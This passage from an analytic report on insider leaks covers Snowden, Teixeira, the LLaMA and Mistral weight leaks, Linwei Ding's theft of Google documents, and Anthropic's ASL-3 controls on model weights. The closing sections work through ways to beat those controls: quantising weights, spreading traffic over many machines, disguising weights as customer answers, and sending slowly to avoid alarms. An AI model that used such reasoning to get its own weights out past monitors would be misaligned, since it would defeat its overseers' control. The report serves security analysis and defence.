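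The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was slower still and set up its programme in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) broke the six standards into 26 requirements and found that the department had not fully met seven of them. The department did not monitor users on all its classified networks, and it could not say how large the gap was because it had never counted its stand-alone networks. It also had no formal training in privacy and civil liberties for the people running the programme, so one of the official answers to the critics had mostly not been put into practice.

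The department's problems persisted even though independent reviewers had given it about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015. One group of reviewers, from NASA, stopped work early because the department was making so little progress on its suggestions. Part of the trouble was that two offices shared control. The senior official sat in the security office, while the people who analysed incidents worked for the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the secretary of energy. There was similar confusion in Manning's brigade, where witnesses could not agree on whose job it was to report her.

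The department rewrote its rules in December 2024 and put the analysts under the senior official. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, most of them because of the new rules. The department still had to finish a system for tracking its responses to reviewers' findings, and to show that it had identified the money, staff and technology the programme needed.

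## Two later leaks that tested the reforms: Snowden and Teixeira

Agencies had until 20 May 2013 to set up their insider threat programmes. On that day Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, flew to Hong Kong with a large collection of the agency's secret files, which he gave to journalists. Ten years later the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a young airman in Massachusetts who had posted Top Secret documents for his friends on Discord, an online chat service. Teixeira's case is the better test of the reforms, because Snowden left before most of them had taken effect.

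### An administrator in Hawaii

Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, someone who maintains computers and so has more control over them than ordinary users. NSA officials told NPR in September 2013 that his duties included moving sensitive documents to safer parts of the agency's network, which gave him cover for copying them. The New York Times later reported that he had used a web crawler, a program much like Manning's Wget, to collect files automatically. When colleagues questioned him, he said he was doing network maintenance, and they believed him.

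The NSA had newer software for catching insiders, but according to Reuters it had not installed it at the Hawaii site where Snowden worked because the network connection there was too slow. Manning's base in Iraq, also hard to equip, had not received the Pentagon's monitoring software either.

Keith Alexander, the agency's director, announced a two-person rule for administrators that June. Under this rule, a form of two-party authorisation, one person's request takes effect only when a second person approves it. In August he said that the agency would cut the number of administrators, then about 1,000, by roughly 90 percent and automate their work. Both measures suit administrators better than analysts. An analyst may open dozens of documents a day, too many for anyone to approve each one, but an administrator rarely needs to copy a whole store of files, so waiting for a colleague's approval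 causes little delay.

The agency was slow to carry them out. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in August 2016 that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with special privileges. It could not say how many it had started with, because its list had become corrupted.

### A technician's reach

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in September 2019 and served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod. His main job was to maintain and repair the classified workstations that other members of the wing used, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Although he was not an analyst, the government cleared him for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence in 2021 because the workstations handled both.

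He also had an account on JWICS, the Top Secret network, and could search reporting from across the intelligence agencies. A technician needs to know that a search page returns results, but he doesn't need to read them. The system didn't separate testing the page from reading the results.

The unit relied instead on two user agreements that Teixeira signed in July 2021, which prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). He promised not to open or research any file that his job did not require, and he consented to monitoring. One agreement included the words "system security depends upon YOU". Unlike Manning's brigade, which had lost its forms, Teixeira's unit still had his agreements, with his initials beside almost every line, but having them did not change which files he could open.

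The unit's leaders had also made the promise harder to interpret. In a report released in December 2023, the Air Force inspector general found that they had encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings under the slogan "know your why". The idea was that people who repaired the network would take more care if they understood what it was for. That is reasonable, but a much less sensitive talk could have explained that. The inspector general thought the briefings contained more classified detail than the purpose required and left people unsure when to question a colleague's need to know. For example, a supervisor has less reason to object to a technician reading about Ukraine if the technician attended a Top Secret briefing on it that week.

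Teixeira often worked the night shift, whose members could spend hours alone in parts of the building. The inspector general found that the unit did not monitor what anyone printed.

His background had given some grounds for caution. In March 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police then refused him a firearms card. He said he had been talking about a video game. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the government in support. According to the inspector general, the unit's commanders did not receive details from his background investigation that might have led them to watch him more closely. Still, a teenager's remarks are weak evidence that he will leak documents four years later.

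### The warnings

In early 2022, around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Teixeira began searching for intelligence unrelated to his work. His supervisors noticed him doing this several times. Prosecutors filed three Air Force memos about these incidents, and VOA quoted the memos.

On 15 September 2022, supervisors recorded that someone had seen Teixeira taking notes on classified information, and that they had told him to stop taking notes of any kind on it. The inspector general added that he had written on a Post-it note, and that nobody checked the note or made sure he destroyed it. In October, a supervisor suspected that he was ignoring an order to stop "deep diving" into intelligence, repeated the order and told him to focus on his job. In late January 2023, a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work.

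Teixeira's supervisors had much better warnings than Manning's outbursts. They saw him reading and copying secrets he did not need, and they kept seeing him do it after they had told him to stop.

They seem to have treated this mainly as neglect of his duties, since they told him to get back to work but left his access alone. The inspector general found that three members of the unit knew they had to report the information they had to security officials and deliberately did not. Some feared that the officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that if any of the three had reported it, the officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

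Teixeira at first posted typed paragraphs, and began posting photographs of documents only in January 2023. If the unit had suspended his account in September or October 2022, he could still have passed on what he had already read, but he would probably have had few or none of the documents he later photographed. A mistaken suspension would have done little harm, because a suspended technician can still repair unclassified computers during an investigation.

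### From the workstation to the internet

*Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023), written by the agent who applied for the arrest warrant, describes how the documents left the building. It relies heavily on the account of a member of the Discord server, a private group of chat rooms that Teixeira ran for people interested in wars and world affairs. Teixeira told this member that he had started taking documents home to photograph because he had become worried about being caught transcribing them at work. The timing suggests that the order against taking notes led him to type less and print more.

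Typing out documents had limited how much Teixeira could share. In December 2022 he told the group that he left a lot out because he was not going to type 35 pages. He also invited members to request subjects that interested them. Paper copies let him share whole documents, including the maps and classification markings that made them convincing to strangers. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he posted images of hundreds of documents.

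Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said that Teixeira had wanted to impress anonymous friends. Unlike Manning and Snowden, Teixeira did not try to reach the press. But in February 2023 the member who later spoke to the FBI reposted a Top Secret document about the war in Ukraine elsewhere on the internet. The document had been circulating for at least five weeks when the first news reports appeared on about 6 April. The government seems to have learned of the leak at about the same time as the public.

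Investigators then took a week to find him. They interviewed the member on 10 April, and two days later Discord gave them the name and home address from the account's billing records. The FBI arrested Teixeira on 13 April. He had already told others to delete their messages, and agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster outside his house.

Logs from two agencies confirmed the identification. One set showed that he had opened the Ukraine document about a day before the member reposted it. The other showed that on 6 April he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak", presumably to learn whether anyone suspected him.

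### Control by control

| Control | Manning, 2009–2010 | Teixeira, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited by job | None on the cable database | None that kept a technician out of intelligence reports |
| Discs and drives | Any user could burn a disc | Security staff issued all media and checked it in and out |
| Printing | Discs made it unnecessary | Nobody monitored print jobs |
| Signed rules | The brigade lost the forms | The unit kept them |
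| Record of activity | Showed which computer | Showed which user |
| First use of the record to identify the leaker | After Manning had confessed to a stranger | After the documents were in the news |
| What supervisors had noticed | Outbursts and distress | Reading and note-taking outside the job |

The reforms had gone furthest in restricting discs and drives. Under the agreements Teixeira signed, users could not bring in their own media, and only the security office could move a file from a secret network to a less secret one. The written rules don't prove that the unit followed them, but Teixeira typed out intelligence reports by hand and then carried paper home, so he probably had no easy way to copy the files.

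This matters because it limits the size of a leak. Manning took more than 700,000 items, while Teixeira's case concerned hundreds of documents. But the number of documents understates the harm Teixeira did. Many of his documents were Top Secret, whereas nothing in Manning's main collections was, and some seem to have come from briefings for senior Pentagon officials. They were also current, and a report on troop positions in an ongoing war can help the other side more than thousands of old cables.

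Staff could still carry out printed documents, and preventing this would not have required new technology. A printer on a classified network can record who prints what, and hold a Top Secret job until a second person releases it. Guards can also search bags at the door. These checks would be a nuisance for analysts who print all day. But a technician has hardly any reason to print intelligence reports, so a rule that applied only to support staff would have stopped Teixeira's printing and inconvenienced almost nobody. He could still have memorised what he read, but he would have gone back to sharing paragraphs of text.

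Limits on volume would have worked well against Manning but would have been useless against Teixeira. Prosecutors say that he opened hundreds of documents between February 2022 and April 2023. If the true number was 500, he averaged little more than one a day, which is below any sensible cap, compared with Manning's 19,300 cables a day.

Role-based access, by contrast, would still have let Manning read the Iraq reports, but it would have blocked nearly everything Teixeira took. His job required no intelligence reports, so even a crude rule separating people who maintain the system from people who read what is on it would have been enough. Roles are much easier to define for technicians than for analysts, and Snowden's 2013 leak had already shown why it was worth starting with technicians.

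Some technicians do need to open files, for example to find out why a document will not display. They can use test documents for most of this, and ask the user to be present for the rest.

### What the logs were worth

On 17 April 2023, four days after Teixeira's arrest, an FBI agent watched a specialist audit his searches on a system that serves the whole intelligence community. The audit found hundreds of searches going back to 26 February 2022, many of them about the war in Ukraine. In July 2022 he had also looked up several mass shootings, including those in Las Vegas and Uvalde. The U.S. Department of Justice used these results to argue that the court should keep him in jail.

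The logs were excellent evidence because they identified the user and covered more than a year. They provided very little protection, since the court papers mention no alert before the documents became public. Teixeira had also agreed in writing that the government could monitor him, but knowing this did not deter him.

An automatic alarm would have had to account for Teixeira's job as a technician. Hundreds of searches about Ukraine in 2022 would have looked normal from an intelligence analyst, so an alarm that didn't factor in people's jobs would have flagged much of the staff. GAO had found this baseline problem in 2015.

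But the unit did not need an automatic alarm, because people had already noticed him taking notes. By 15 September 2022 the system held more than six months of his searches. If his supervisors had gone to a security officer that day, and the officer had asked for the same audit that the FBI later requested, the audit would have shown that the note-taking was part of a habit. Under the 2012 standards, agencies were supposed to combine supervisors' reports with network records for this reason. This depends on supervisors sending in their reports, which the supervisors in this unit did not do.

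### Punishment

Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully keeping and passing on national defence information. On 12 November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) noted that he still faced military charges. At a court-martial in March 2025 he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a dishonourable discharge.

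The Air Force also disciplined 15 other people, from sergeants to colonels, for failing in their duties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* named the two most senior. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing, and Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group, received administrative action over the group's culture and compliance with the rules. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reported that others received non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023), the Air Force took away the group's intelligence mission when it identified Teixeira, and other units were still doing the work that December.

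The Air Force went much further than the Army had with Manning's brigade. Supervisors elsewhere may be less willing to stay silent now that the Air Force has shown that failing to report can end a career. But the members of Teixeira's unit who kept quiet were worried that security officials would overreact, and heavier punishments don't ease that worry. A supervisor who expects a report to ruin a young airman will still be tempted to handle the matter privately.

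### The Pentagon's review of 2023

Four days after Teixeira's arrest, the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) began a 45-day review of its security programmes and told its organisations to check at once whether they were following the existing rules. One rule already required them to appoint a Top Secret control officer and to record every time someone received, copied or transferred Top Secret material. If Teixeira's unit had applied that rule to its printers, there would have been a record of his printouts that somebody was responsible for checking. The rule dates from a time when secrets were mostly on paper and clerks made the copies, but any user with a printer can now create a Top Secret document without a clerk seeing it.

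Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, approved the review's initial findings and issued orders on 30 June (Clark, 2023, *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*). Officials had to appoint control officers, keep a central list of secure rooms, and ban personal electronic devices from them. A new joint office would oversee insider threat work and user monitoring across all military networks. Most deadlines fell within about three months.

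Central lists and device bans are sensible, but they do little to stop someone from carrying paper home and photographing it there. The joint office is more relevant, but it was at least the second attempt to put someone in charge, after the programme office of 2017.

In his most interesting order, Austin told organisations outside the intelligence community to explain why their staff needed compartmented information, Task & Purpose reported. A senior official told reporters that the number of people with Top Secret access had been growing since the attacks of September 2001, which had produced a patchwork of policies that confused security managers, according to TIME. Checking need-to-know for whole groups of people is manageable and could remove many unused accounts. But Teixeira worked for an intelligence unit, so the order might well have left his account alone. The department also planned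 to clarify what need-to-know meant for printed and electronic material, CBS News reported. That would have helped more in his unit, where leaders were briefing technicians on Top Secret intelligence.

The Pentagon did not release the review, as Federal News Network noted, so outsiders cannot compare the orders with the full findings. They also cannot tell from the orders alone how much changed in practice. GAO had found gaps in the earlier reforms by examining individual organisations.

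In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had drafted a plan to require strict nondisclosure agreements and random lie-detector tests for more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff. The plan responded to leaks to the press under a new administration and was not a continuation of Austin's orders. Teixeira had already signed several nondisclosure agreements. A lie-detector test might have deterred or caught him, but the tests also produce false alarms, and his unit could have stopped him without a test by closing his account after the first written warning.

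## AI secrets that leaked through people with authorised access

AI companies have also lost secrets through people they had given access. Model weights from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024 leaked onto the public internet after each company gave copies to outsiders. At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand internal documents in 2022 and 2023. A jury found that Ding had stolen secrets about chips and data centres, which did not include model weights.

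### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could study large models because training and running them took so much computing power, and that this had slowed work on bias, toxic output and false statements. Meta therefore offered the weights to academics, industry laboratories, and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations. They applied through a link in the research paper, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial use.

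Meta had little control over the model files once an approved researcher had downloaded them. The licence was a promise, much like the agreements that Manning and Teixeira signed. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown notices, including one about a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, but people on 4chan already said they had the model running. This was the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model, according to Vice's *Facebook’s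 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This could mean that an approved researcher passed on the files, or that someone got approval under false pretences. Stricter vetting would do more to prevent the second than the first. In either case, the copying happened on other people's computers, so Meta had nothing to detect before the leak.

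In June 2023, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment from the LLaMA leak. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* reported that the senators told him Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also hinted that Meta might not have minded the leak much, because its chief AI scientist had described open models as commercially important to the company.

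Meta's later conduct fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. Fortune (2023) reported that the company said it would continue its open research despite the leak. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, with weights that most companies could use commercially as well as for research. A company that is fairly relaxed about its weights getting out has less reason to examine applicants closely, so LLaMA is weak evidence about how well a lab could vet people if it tried. It is better evidence about the risk of handing out copies, because Meta had to rely on every recipient not to share the weights, and its restriction lasted about a week.

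### A Mistral customer's copy

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan to the files of an unfamiliar model called Miqu-1-70B. The Decoder reported that the model did at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 beat it on one benchmark. Users began to guess that it came from Mistral.

Mistral had retrained Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days of the leak that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released the model, according to VentureBeat. Mensch called it an old model that the company had distributed "quite openly". The customer presumably had the weights so that it could run the model on its own computers.

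The weights Mistral lost were a reworked version of weights that Meta had already published, and Mistral had newer models. Mistral had finished the main training by the time it released its first model in September 2023, so the customer could have had the copy for as long as four months before the upload revealed the leak.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a file came from. If a company puts a different watermark in each customer's copy, it can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch's statement doesn't show that Mistral traced the leak this way, but tracing is the obvious reason to use a watermark. It may also discourage people who know about it and care about being caught. The watermark didn't prevent this upload, and identifying the customer could not make the model private again.

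It was also a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the smaller version often works nearly as well. A thief who can quantise a model before taking it may therefore have to move only a quarter as much data.

The person who leaked the model worked for a customer of Mistral, and Mistral could not vet, supervise or discipline the customer's staff. The State Department was in a similar position when it relied on the Pentagon to control which soldiers read its cables.

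### How Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Ding helped develop software that made graphics processing units, chips widely used to train AI models, work efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding's job authorised him to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that ran them, and the AI models they supported. The indictment also states that Google limited the secrets at issue to employees whose duties related to them, which amounts to a need-to-know rule.

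Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, and that some documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). One of them, Grant Fondo, said that Google's staff were not labelling documents correctly and that nobody seemed to understand the system. The prosecution and defence may both have been right, about different documents. If the defence's account is accurate, Google was sharing some of these documents with most of its workforce, and its labels had the same weakness as SIPDIS, the caption that embassy staff added to cables by rote.

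Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network. On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying text from internal documents into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converting the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped Ding evade immediate detection. A system that recognises confidential documents by their labels or file details could easily miss a new PDF made from a note.

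The uploads continued until the spring of 2023. When prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, they cited more than 500 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By the trial, the figure was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

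In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded another company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. Ding's employment agreement forbade work that competed with Google's business, and Ding did not tell Google about either start-up.

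### What Google noticed

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. On 8 December, Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and denied planning to leave. Ding also signed a statement that all the copies were gone.

Google seems to have been satisfied with this for three weeks. Around 29 December, it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off Ding's access, searched his network activity logs and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier, in May 2022.

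An investigator who ran the same search on 8 December could have found the earlier uploads before Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer. Ding did so after signing the promise, and less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched Ding's home the day before.

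Google also compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges, to detect anyone who seemed to be in two places at once. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to their American office. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. Someone willing to do that might also approve a friend's request for data.

### What the courts decided

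In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The categories covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips together, the software that runs them, and a custom network card, but not model weights. Prosecutors built the case on 105 documents, so the charges don't establish what was in the other 1,150. But Ding's method of pasting material into notes would have been almost useless for copying a hundred gigabytes of weights.

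To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Their evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with state-controlled bodies. Most of this evidence dated from late 2023, months after the main uploads ended. Judge Vince Chhabria told prosecutors in June that they had never linked those plans to the earlier copying, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December 2023, but the judge did not think they had presented it to the jury as a theft.

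Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit Zhisuan and its founder, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

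MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted in October that Ding is appealing. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had backed Zhisuan. Some coverage, including China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), mentioned the espionage conviction without saying that the judge had overturned it.

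The harm to Google is harder to establish than the theft. Prosecutors said the documents would let someone skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. The defence replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

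Ding's sentence was far shorter than Teixeira's 15 years or Manning's original 35. Company secrets do not have the same legal protection as classified ones. Trade-secret law still covers employees like Ding after *Van Buren*, but it requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not. They lost, but a lab that opened its secrets to everyone and labelled them carelessly would give a future defendant a better argument.

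### Ding and Manning

Ding and Manning both used access that came with their jobs to move files to places their employers did not control, but they copied the files at very different speeds.

| | Manning's copying of the cables | Ding's main uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 251,287 | 1,255 |
| Time spent copying | 13 days | About 11 months |
| Average per day | About 19,300 | Fewer than 4 |
| Route out | Disc | Personal cloud account |
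| First copying to discovery | About two months | About 19 months |
| What prompted the discovery | Confession to a stranger | Appearance at an investor conference |

The kind of daily cap that would have limited Manning would probably have missed Ding. Opening four design documents in a day is normal work for an engineer, so a cap low enough to stop Ding would also have kept Ding's colleagues from working. The destination was much more suspicious than the volume, because it is hard to think of a good reason for an engineer to keep a thousand design documents in a personal account. An alarm based on the running total sent to personal accounts could have worked, but only if the software had counted the converted PDFs.

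Ding also gave supervisors less to notice. Manning had frightened colleagues, and Teixeira's supervisors had caught him reading and taking notes on material outside his job. Ding took documents close to his own work, and prosecutors described no complaint from a colleague before December 2023. In both Manning's and Ding's cases, though, the logs had recorded the copying long before anyone checked them for it.

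Meta and Mistral had no such logs to examine, because after they sent out the weights, any record of further copying was on the recipients' computers.

### Later accusations and undetected thefts

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files to personal storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The complaint gives only one side's account and doesn't establish that a theft took place. If the allegation is true, then, as in Ding's case, an employee preparing to leave took files that the job had made available.

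All of these cases became public partly because somebody exposed them. The people who leaked the Meta and Mistral models posted them publicly, Ding promoted a company to investors, and xAI went to court. An employee who copied weights for a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to avoid attention, and so would the service. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the lab might never find out, and a lab that did find out might choose not to disclose it.

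We therefore can't infer from the public cases how often insiders steal AI secrets. None of the three main cases involved an employee taking the weights of a leading lab's best model. Labs may guard those weights well, or such large files may be too awkward to steal, but someone may also have taken them without being caught. Google had a monitoring system and analysts, yet it missed Ding's main uploads for more than a year and a half.

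## How AI labs limit their own staff's access to weights

Google's monitoring missed most of what Ding took, partly because copying a few design documents a day looks like ordinary work. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because a full copy is so large that moving it should be easy to notice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on this size in one of its controls and has published a fairly detailed account of the others.

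Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the strength of its protections to what its models can do. Once a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company has to guard the model's weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard. It activated the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's stated aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company said it had added more than 100 controls and that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

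### The controls and what SIPRNet had instead

Two-party authorisation affects staff most directly. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which compares it to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Nobody has standing access to critical systems under that design, and even small labs can afford it.

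When Manning used SIPRNet, it had neither two-person authorization nor automatic expiry of access to the cables. The two-person kiosks introduced after the leak controlled only the burning of discs, whereas Anthropic requires a second person to agree before anyone can access the weights. Manning could open the cables for as long as she had a working SIPRNet computer, whatever she was working on. With automatic expiry, nobody has to remember to remove an employee's access when they change teams. Anthropic also expects expiry to make monitoring easier, because fewer people have access at any moment.

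The weakness of two-party authorisation is that the second person approves access based on a stated reason, but doesn't approve everything done during that access. A researcher with a good reason to load the weights will get permission, and could then try to copy them. Approvers may also be friends of the person asking, like the colleague who scanned Ding's badge.

Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets its computers run only programs on an approved list. The Army had a written rule to the same effect but did not enforce it with software. An enforced list would have stopped Manning from fetching the cables with Wget. It would protect an AI lab less against its own engineers, because the tools they need for their work can also copy files, and they can write a few lines of code in an approved programming language to do much of what Wget does. Anthropic says only that the list,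 with other software on its devices, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

The people who maintain these controls could try to weaken them, a problem similar to the one the National Security Agency had with Snowden. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically to record who made each one. Claude helps review routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files.

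| Anthropic's control | Nearest equivalent on SIPRNet |
|---|---|
| Second person approves access to weights | None in 2010; later, two people at a kiosk to burn a disc |
| Access expires automatically | None on the cable database |
| Computers refuse unapproved programs | A written rule that the laptops did not enforce |
| Reviews of changes to security code | Not known |
| Egress limit | None in 2010; later, few machines could write to discs |
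| Central logs with automatic alerts | Logs that nobody checked in time |

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so in May 2025 some people or systems could still get around some of the controls. Such exceptions are normal in a new security programme, but similar ones are also how disc burners stayed in use on SIPRNet after the Pentagon had turned off thumb drives.

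### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic considers this control more unusual than the others. It explained in its announcement that the size of the weights helps defenders, because a thief has to move a very large file through a slow connection. An unusual flow of data can trigger an alarm, and the security system can then block it. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hopes eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had already broken into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

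The announcement gives no figure for the cap, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, and that data can leave at no more than 10 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a slow home internet connection. The weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them out at 10 million bits a second would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

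The cables would have gone through the same connection in minutes. As plain text they total roughly 1.6 gigabytes, or about 6,400 characters for each of the 251,287 cables, a plausible length for a two-page document. Manning's laptop exchanged more data than this with the server, nearly 10 gigabytes in the first five days, but that would still have taken just a little over two hours.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
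|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |
| The same model at half a byte per weight | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
| The cables as plain text | 1.6 gigabytes | 21 minutes |
| 14,000 pages of documents | 42 megabytes | 34 seconds |
| One page describing a training method | 3 kilobytes | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The second row shows that a thief who compresses the model by quantising it, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral copy, can cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to less than five. A lab therefore has to set its cap for the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. If it also has a smaller model with 100 billion weights, a copy at half a byte per weight would take about 11 hours to transfer out.

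The cap must also apply to the total traffic leaving the protected environment. If 100 computers each sent 10 megabits a second, together they could send the full model in under four and a half hours.

Such a cap is awkward for a lab that sells access to its models. Suppose a million people are reading answers at once, each receiving ten words a second. At six bytes a word, the answers alone take up 480 megabits a second, 48 times the cap in the example. A thief who could disguise weights as answers would get the full model out in just over nine hours at that rate. The lab therefore needs to send customers' answers by a separate route and check that nothing else leaves that way. It can then apply a tight cap to all other outgoing traffic. Computers used only for research should be easier to protect, since they don't serve customers.

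An egress limit slows a theft, which helps only if somebody notices before it is complete. Manning's download of the cables ran for 13 days without setting off an alarm, and Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. Under an egress limit, a thief could have sent the quantised model within 13 days and the full model within 19 months. Anthropic's plan to combine the limit with an automatic alarm is therefore much better than a limit alone. A thief could try to avoid triggering the alarm by sending only one megabit a second, but the full model would then take about six months to send. By that time the lab would probably have released a better model, though the old weights could still be dangerous.

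The egress limit also applies only to network connections, so a thief could still carry weights out of the building on a drive, as Manning carried out files on discs. To guard against this, Anthropic has to rely on its restrictions on where staff may store weights, its controls on entry to its offices and its procedures for destroying storage media.

### Secrets too small to slow down

Egress limits are useless for the items in the last two rows of the table. Ding took about 14,000 pages from Google. At 3,000 characters a page, they would pass through the connection in about half a minute. A training method may fit on one page, and an engineer who understands it can remember it.

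Such a secret can be very valuable to a competitor that already has the chips to train a large model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the hacker down. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers only weights, and the company protects its other secrets separately.

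Controls on small secrets have to limit who learns them, so they look much more like traditional compartmentation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's private meeting rooms are in a separate area from its public ones and have different entry rules. At Meta, the group working on the most advanced models has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

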